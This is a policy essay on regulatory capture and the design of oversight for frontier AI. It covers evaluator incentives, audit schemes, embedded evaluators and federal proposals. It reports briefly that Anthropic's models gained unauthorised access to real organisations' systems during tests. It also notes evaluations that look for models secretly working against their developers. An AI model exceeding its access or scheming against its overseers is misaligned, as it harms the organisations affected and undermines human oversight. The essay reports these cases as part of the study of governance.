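A delay would cost the company and its customers $100 million. Releasing a dangerous model would cost the public $1 billion, so if this model has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, the expected cost of release is 0.3 × $1 billion = $300 million. The regulator should delay it, and any other model with more than a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous.

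The company will know about an unnecessary delay on the day it starts. It can count the lost sales and complain to reporters or the White House. If the extra tests find no problems, its complaint will look justified within two months, and sooner if a rival releases a similar model without incident. Some officials will be sympathetic. In the order itself, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump writes that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

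An evaluator who rightly delays the release of an AI model may still face complaints. In Leaver's model of utility regulation, a rate review reveals the utility's true costs, so a commissioner who was right to open one gets the credit. But if an AI company uses a two-month delay to fix its model, no attack happens, and nobody can see what the delay prevented. Secret test results make it even harder for the evaluator to show that she was right.

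A mistaken decision to release a model could go unnoticed for months or years. If an attacker uses the model against a hospital, the staff may not know that he used AI, or which model. Security researchers, a whistleblower or another country's testing institute might discover the fault. A rival developer would gain from exposing it, but might hold back because the same evaluator may review its own model next.

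The developer is likely to know the most about its models' failures and has the least reason to report them, although companies sometimes do. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It reported three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Suppose a delay that turns out to be unnecessary has a 90 per cent chance of drawing public criticism. If a release turns out to be wrong, there is only a 10 per cent chance that anyone will trace the harm to the evaluator, but the criticism will hurt her five times as much. The first row of figures below shows the expected damage to her reputation.

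| | If she delays | If she releases |
|---|---|---|
| Before a public accident | 0.7 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.63 | 0.3 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.15 |
| After a public accident | 0.7 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.14 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.20 |

An evaluator who cared only about her reputation would release this model. She would delay a model only if she thought it had more than a 64 per cent chance of being dangerous, although the public would be better off with a delay whenever that chance was above 10 per cent.

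In the second row, we assume that an attack using another AI model has closed several hospitals, and that investigators have found a doubtful test result in the files of the official who approved that model. Reporters and legislators now want to see every doubtful result, so the chance of exposure for a wrong release rises to 80 per cent. Companies are reluctant to complain about safety checks in public, so the chance of criticism for an unnecessary delay falls to 20 per cent. The same evaluator now delays the model, although the test result has not changed.

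She would delay any model with more than about a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. That would be too strict for models between 5 and 10 per cent, because the public would be better off if they were released. With these invented numbers, the accident replaces a large error with a smaller one in the opposite direction, and the large error would return as public attention faded.

Criticism will reverse direction only if people see the accident and connect it with AI. The break-ins of summer 2026 had only part of this effect. Some leaders of AI companies said progress should slow down, but the agreement the companies signed with Trump in September was voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Most voters had probably lost nothing they could see.

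Evaluators who can't delay a model may still have the same bias, because they choose how strongly to word a warning. Rapid turnover of directors at the American centre could make it worse, because regulators in Leaver's model fear criticism more when their terms are short.

### Is AI unusually open to capture?

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, by which he means powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. A summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives three reasons: the technology is complex, the stakes are high, and a few large companies hold much of the power. All three are true of AI, but they don't always favour the industry.

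Complexity helps companies when officials have nobody else to ask. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites an argument that existing agencies lack the expertise and resources to regulate new technologies, which is one reason they turn to industry experts. But a utility's rate of return is also complicated, and consumer advocates have reduced it by hiring their own experts. The British testing institute has found faults in leading AI models. So a government can hire some of the expertise it lacks, if developers let its experts see the models.

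When the stakes are high, a company would spend more to get a favourable rule, but everyone else could also lose more from it. Each household in a rate case has too little at stake to organise, but a model that can attack computer networks threatens some well-organised groups, including banks and the security services. In 2026 the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director, who are much harder to ignore than individual householders, pushed for more say over model testing.

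Metcalf's point about concentration is strongest where developers want the same thing, because a few companies can share the cost of a campaign more easily than thousands could. It is weaker in the dispute over whether federal law should override state AI rules, since rich donors have funded both sides. Smaller developers and people who want less AI could still lose whichever side wins. Metcalf is particularly concerned about safety rules that protect the largest companies from competition, and a disagreement between two of those companies does not prevent such rules.

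Dickinson also argues that rules for AI will go out of date, because lawmakers have to guess where the technology is going and agencies find it slow and legally risky to revise their rules. He would rather let courts apply general law, such as fraud and negligence law, than have legislatures write special rules for AI. He is right that an agency that needs years to change a rule will struggle with models that are replaced within months. But an outdated rule can hurt the industry as easily as help it, so slowness alone is not capture. Courts also mostly act only after an injured person sues, and the hospital in the example may never learn whom to sue.

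All of these arguments treat the industry as the stronger party. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* also considers a regulator powerful enough to "retaliate against labs that fall out of political favour". The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic after their dispute over military uses shows that this worry is realistic, whatever the merits of that dispute. A utility that suspects retaliation can demand reasons on the record and appeal. An AI developer has less protection when testing is voluntary and secret, and the public has less protection against a deal between the developer and the officials.

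### Drugs, aircraft and banks

Drug regulation looks closest to the hypothetical decision, because officials have to judge a product on uncertain evidence before the public gets it. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering a similar approval system for frontier AI. But the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with the power of AI companies, attributes the strength of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to its ability to keep a drug off the market. No comparable point exists at which every AI model needs permission to proceed, and it isn't obvious which companies would have to seek it, since even a retailer that builds an AI system for its own use might count.

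The power to refuse approval doesn't prevent capture either. AI Now cites a 2022 estimate that company fees pay for 65 per cent of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates with the industry over how it will use the money. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation. A later job is weak evidence of a bargain, but similar fees would give AI officials a reason to keep developers content. The testing centre doesn't have that reason because taxpayers fund it.

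Aviation regulators, like AI regulators, depend heavily on the industry's engineers. The Federal Aviation Administration lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers certify parts of a design on its behalf. But a crash is public, and investigators can usually work out what caused it. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the agency grounded the model for 20 months. An AI evaluator's mistake is much less likely to produce such clear evidence.

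Bank supervision is the closest of the three to AI oversight. Supervisors watch a company continuously instead of approving each product, an approach the Carnegie Endowment suggests for AI developers. They see confidential information, much of it from the bank, and a problem can build up for years before outsiders notice. One bank's failure can also harm people who never dealt with it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, bank supervision began by agreement among the banks and only later became binding under statute. The comparison is weakest on measurement, because a supervisor can count a bank's capital in dollars and set a minimum, but there is no agreed unit for how dangerous an AI model is.

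## What the evidence implies for the design of an AI regulator

A legislature that creates an AI regulator must decide how long its officials serve, where they may work afterwards, who can dismiss them and what they must publish. If officials are selfish, the rules should limit what anyone can offer them or threaten them with, whereas if they are public-spirited, the rules should attract such people and give them the facts and freedom to use their judgement. The table shows the expected effects of the main safeguards under each account of officials' motives.

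| Safeguard | Public choice | Public spirit | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long fixed terms | Weaken groups that work through reappointment, but leave more time for secret deals | Let officials learn the work and act on their beliefs | Weaken the president's or governor's hold |
| Limits on later employment | Remove a reward for leniency | Keep away able people who would have been honest anyway | Little effect |
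| In-house technical staff on good pay | Make the agency less dependent on the company's facts | Help honest officials get the answer right, though high pay may attract people who care less | Help only if political leaders want the answer |
| Publicly funded advocate | Gives scattered people an organised voice | Supplies facts that officials would miss | Lasts while legislators fund it |
| Duty to publish findings and reasons | Makes favours harder to hide | Lets careful officials show that they were right | Makes quiet orders harder to give |
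| Protection from dismissal | Shields captured officials as well as honest ones | Lets officials follow their beliefs | Removes the most direct means of control |

### Terms of office and dismissal

The utility evidence supports fairly long terms, since commissioners with longer terms opened more rate reviews when costs fell. But few of the terms Leaver studied were longer than six years, so her results don't support appointing an evaluator for life.

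A long term also keeps a bad official in office. States limit the damage by having several commissioners and staggering their terms. If an AI regulator had five members with five-year terms, one of which ended each year, a new president would normally not be able to appoint a majority until the third year.

A fixed term helps only if nobody can cut it short. The White House asked a director of the federal testing centre to resign after four days. Career staff are vulnerable too. Moynihan writes in *The Department of Now* that the federal government lost one in six employees in a single year, including many of its best technologists.

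A law that allows dismissal only for misconduct or neglect would prevent a president from removing an evaluator just for being inconvenient. Presidents dispute Congress's power to limit whom they dismiss, so a federal regulator might not get this protection. State agencies don't face that dispute, which is a modest reason to leave some oversight to the states.

### What a hiring ban costs

The accounts conflict most over limits on regulators' later employment. Many utility commissioners went on to work in or close to the industries they had regulated, but that alone doesn't show that a ban is needed. Researchers could compare commissions in states with and without such bans, though the comparison would not show how many good candidates never applied.

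Suppose an engineer could earn $1 million a year at a developer and the regulator offers her $200,000. Four years at the regulator would cost her $3.2 million in lost pay. If the law then bars her from working for any developer for two years, and she earns $300,000 a year at a university in the meantime, she loses another $1.4 million. The ban mainly deters able engineers who are only moderately committed, since people with a strong sense of mission might still apply, as might people whom no developer would hire.

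A six-month ban would cost her only $350,000. Developers replace their models within months, so much of her inside knowledge would still be out of date before she could use it. But the shorter ban would do little to stop a developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator, because it could easily hold a job open for six months.

A ban on owning shares in AI companies while in office burdens honest officials much less and removes a more direct conflict of interest. Such a ban has also become easier to obey. According to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the company, Anthropic has listed its shares at a value of about $1.5 trillion, so former employees who join a regulator can find a buyer for their shares.

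### Staff, an advocate and published reasons

In-house experts are useful to a regulator whatever motivates its leaders. Utility commissions with more resources and more professional staff imposed stricter safeguards on telephone companies. A federal AI regulator would have to build such a staff while the government is short of technologists.

A regulator can borrow expertise by rotating developers' employees through the agency. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes expert groups that include some of these employees but would require them to stand aside when a report concerns their own employer. This requirement addresses favouritism towards one company but does less about an outlook that engineers at all the developers share.

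An advocate for people at risk from AI could correct the bias towards approving dangerous models. In the earlier example, an evaluator who cares only about her reputation releases most doubtful models, because outsiders trace just one wrong release in ten to her. An advocate with access to test results and incident reports could trace more of them:

| Share of wrong releases traced to the evaluator | She delays a model if its chance of being dangerous is above |
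|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 100% | 15% |

Even a perfect advocate would not remove the whole bias. The public would be better off with a delay whenever the chance was above 10 per cent, but the developer would still criticise the evaluator for nine out of ten unnecessary delays.

An AI advocate would probably achieve much less than consumer advocates have if it lacked the rights they have in rate cases. A publicly funded advocate would add most by speaking for households and small organisations, because banks and hospitals can hire their own experts.

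Developers already publicise an evaluator's unnecessary delays, so a duty to publish would mainly add a public record of the dangerous models she caught. It could still make a timid evaluator more timid, because it gives critics more to attack. The agency could publish its conclusions and reasons at once and hold back details that would help an attacker until the developer had fixed the fault. Officials would then find it harder to use security as a reason for publishing nothing.

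### Do rules for selfish officials make officials selfish?

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey argued in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds out Civic Virtues* (1997) that rules built on distrust can destroy people's motivation to do what they think is right. Close monitoring or payment for each act may make people feel distrusted or see the task as a transaction. They then make less effort out of conviction, and the rule backfires if this loss is greater than the gain in discipline.

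Some of the evidence for this comes from a Swiss community where Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste store. About half said yes, but only about a quarter did when the question included an offer of payment. Accepting the store out of duty evidently felt different from accepting it for money. But the respondents were citizens answering a survey, and a professional evaluator who already earns a salary may react differently to a conflict-of-interest rule.

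One argument for restricting officials is that rules must work even when the worst officials are in charge. The philosopher David Hume advised designers of constitutions to assume that every man is a knave, and Munger defends public choice theory on similar grounds. Honest evaluators don't need a ban on gifts, but one dishonest evaluator could do more damage than many honest ones can prevent.

Suppose an agency has 100 evaluators, one of them corrupt, and each honest one prevents $10 million of harm a year. A strict code of conduct offends the honest ones, who become 5 per cent less effective, so the public loses about $50 million. If the corrupt evaluator would otherwise cause $200 million of harm, the code is worth having only if it has at least a one-in-four chance of stopping him. Frey's objection therefore matters most for rules a determined cheat can get around. FirstEnergy hid its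 payments in non-profit groups, so requiring officials to declare their gifts would hardly have exposed them.

Good staff, published reasons and an outside advocate restrain dishonest officials without treating honest ones as suspects. Close monitoring and broad hiring bans are more likely to drive good people away. A legislature that is unsure which account is right can start with the safeguards that make sense under either account, and keep its hiring ban short.

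### State laws and the White House accord

Most laws on frontier AI require developers to disclose information. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign laws by the think tank CSIS, finds that these laws repeatedly require developers to write a plan for preventing severe harm, publish it (often with redactions) and assess their models' risks. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei describes three such laws that Anthropic helped to pass, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He argues that disclosure would produce the evidence needed to write narrower rules later.

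Disclosure alone gives the industry no overseer to capture, but it also leaves nobody to check what developers disclose. Several schemes add an overseer:

| Scheme | Who picks the overseer | Who pays | Who can dismiss the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, New York: a state office | The governor, through the head of the Department of Financial Services | The department, which usually charges the companies it supervises | The governor |
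| SB 315, Illinois: annual independent audits | The developer, if the audits work like those of company accounts | The developer, on the same assumption | The developer, by hiring another auditor |
| AB 1405, California, as proposed in 2025: a state register of AI auditors | The client | Presumably the client | The client |
| SB 813, California, as proposed in 2025: certification by private bodies | The developer, from bodies the attorney general approves | Presumably the developer | The developer can leave; the attorney general can withdraw approval |
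| White House accord: an outside auditor | The developer | Presumably the developer | The developer |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI may, under the evaluators' own proposed conditions, if the fee does not depend on the findings | OpenAI, by not renewing the agreement |

The New York office is the only one of these overseers that a developer can neither pick nor drop. If it charges developers for its costs, it will depend on the industry's money, but a developer that disliked a finding could not stop paying. An auditor whom the developer hires each year is more exposed to pressure because, even if her fee is fixed, she may lose the next contract by reporting too many faults.

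The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories had chosen and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

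This is good evidence that the terms of hiring affect what auditors report, because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. AI audits would be harder to check, since an inspector can measure smoke a second time but has no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Still, Illinois could assign auditors as the new system did. California could do so using a register like the one in AB 1405, though a register alone would leave the choice of auditor with the client.

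The White House accord of September 2026 has four layers: companies promise to control and monitor their models, give an internal team the power to check those controls, work with an external auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to receive reports (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Basu (2026) sums up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single test method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*).

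If the public spirit account is right about the companies' leaders, the accord could still do some good, because a director who cares about safety would get reports that she might not otherwise see. But the board also has to think about shareholders, who lose money when a release is late, and no utility commission relies on a company's own directors to decide whether the utility's prices are fair.

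### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei and Altman pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. Such evaluators can see how a company trains and uses a model before release, which an outsider who can only send it questions cannot. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* offers a rough way to compare the gain in access with the loss of independence:

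credited test hours = hours worked × independence × access

Suppose we weight testers' work by multiplying their hours by their access to the model and their independence from the company. As placeholders, we set access at 1 for a tester who can examine the whole model and 0.2 for one who can only send it questions. An embedded evaluator whom the company pays works 100 hours with full access, and a fully independent outsider, whose independence is 1, works 100 hours with the least access. If the evaluator's independence is 0.5, her work counts for 50 hours and the outsider's for 20. The outsider's work would count for more if the evaluator's independence fell below 0.2.

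More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter on how to protect evaluators' independence. Under its conditions, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or do other significant business with it, and payment must not depend on its findings. The signatories also ask companies to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns.

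OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice but thinks the terms fall short of what Altman promised. A team of six from one of the organisations, Apollo Research, will spend four months looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions.

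A more restrictive term lets Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. In a rate case, by contrast, a utility's witnesses testify under oath and opponents can question them in public.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, may set its own priorities when it examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable independently. The owners may have refused out of a sense of mission,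 but they could also have expected a higher price later. If they had sold, Goodfire would have failed the letter's ownership condition.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Even if a completely independent evaluator finds a danger, the company may still release the model.

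### Ball's case for private overseers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposed a way to give private overseers some power without creating a central regulator. The government would authorise several private bodies, and a developer could choose one to check that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over users' misuse of its models. SB 813 offered certified developers a similar bargain.

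Ball argues that a central regulator would be a poor choice for practical and political-economic reasons. Several bodies could try different methods and standards, and public choice theory gives some support for having more than one, since an industry that captured one would not control the rest. But a developer needs only one lenient body to certify it. Suppose certification protects it from $300 million a year in expected claims, and tests and delays would cost it $200 million with a strict body but $50 million with a lenient one. The developer would save money with either, but $150 million more with the lenient one.

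Ball foresees a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. The government oversees the private bodies, so it could withdraw authorisation from one that approved anything put before it. But it would have to recognise a bad assessment, which takes some of the expertise the private bodies were supposed to provide. Lobbyists could also target the officials who grant authorisations.

He argues separately for regulating companies instead of individual models. Legal thresholds based on a model's features go out of date, and a threshold that covers only the leading models today will later cover those of much smaller companies. The argument is good under any of the three accounts, because an outdated threshold would cause as much trouble for an honest official as for a captured one.

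Ball later moved to OpenAI, which could gain from liability protection. He wrote the paper before taking the job, and someone who already favoured private governance might well want to work there, so the move is weak evidence of why he wrote it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's 2026 policy blueprint describes the pre-emption of state law in far more detail than the institutions that would assess developers. If Congress passed only the detailed part, companies would gain relief from state rules before a replacement existed.

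### Amodei's principles and his critics

On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for federal law:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release.
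- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would admit evaluators from the government or from licensed private organisations.
- **A speed limit.** A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- **Pacing.** An agency would set safety requirements for each level of capability and block models that did not meet them.

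These rules would give an overseer much more power than the White House accord does. Licensed private evaluators would be less dependent on developers if the government assigned them, but Amodei's proposal allows other arrangements. He cites bank supervision as a model for embedded evaluators. Bank examiners are usually public employees, so a private evaluator whom the developer selected and paid would fit that model poorly.

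Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics see them as an attempt to control the company's rivals. HotAir claims that the organisations able to evaluate AI models have such close financial and personal ties to Anthropic that the company's associates would end up auditing everyone. Such conflicts of interest are a real risk in a small field, but using government employees as evaluators, assigning evaluators at random and disclosing shared funders could reduce it. HotAir also claims that nobody outside a frontier developer has the necessary expertise, but the British testing institute is a counterexample.

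David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he attacked a proposal by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, to oversee AI through a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Sacks said the body would make developers queue for approval and would become "pure regulatory capture". *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive praised the idea. Public choice theory expects an industry to get its way when rivals agree, although these leaders could also agree because the danger is real.

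Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. Critics point to a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. According to an objection that HotAir reproduces, the draft counted a model as "frontier" if its training took 10^25 calculations, while today's leading models take about 10^27. New York and California set the threshold at 10^26. The draft could therefore cover a company that trained a model with 1 per cent of the computation the leaders use, unless another provision exempted it.

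Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translated the company's published ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything it wanted (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). His account would explain missing provisions better than it explains the draft's low threshold. The threshold is the best evidence for the critics' charge, though it could also be a careless copy of an old European figure.

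Other parts of the proposal would cost Anthropic money. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new law. A company that only wanted legal protection would have asked for Ball's bargain. Anthropic has also delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

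Two posts that HotAir reproduces mock these plans for opposite reasons. One suggests that Anthropic wants to slow its rivals to stay ahead, and the other that it wants them to wait while it catches up. A waiting period would set the leader back most, so its effect on Anthropic would depend on who was ahead when the law took effect. The company's own trial of the idea lasts only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A company might choose so short a period sincerely, because its rivals don't have to wait at all, or cynically, because waiting is expensive.

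Other critics find the principles too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that humans can't control (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Mowshowitz supports risk assessments but asks who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough. He suspects that an unwilling company could easily game any required report.

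Amodei suggests that the federal testing centre set the thresholds, according to HotAir. The centre could use its technical knowledge, but it has had no permanent director for months, and officials close to the president stopped it from publishing its assessments. If it could block models, it would be far more valuable to anyone able to influence the White House. A president could use that power to delay a company he disliked or to approve a friend's model.

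Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency instead. They cite two legal scholars who find that regulation by presidential pressure is less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation under a statute. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If he signed it, he would be approving limits on his own power to direct the agency, and that approval may be harder to get than any of the five principles.
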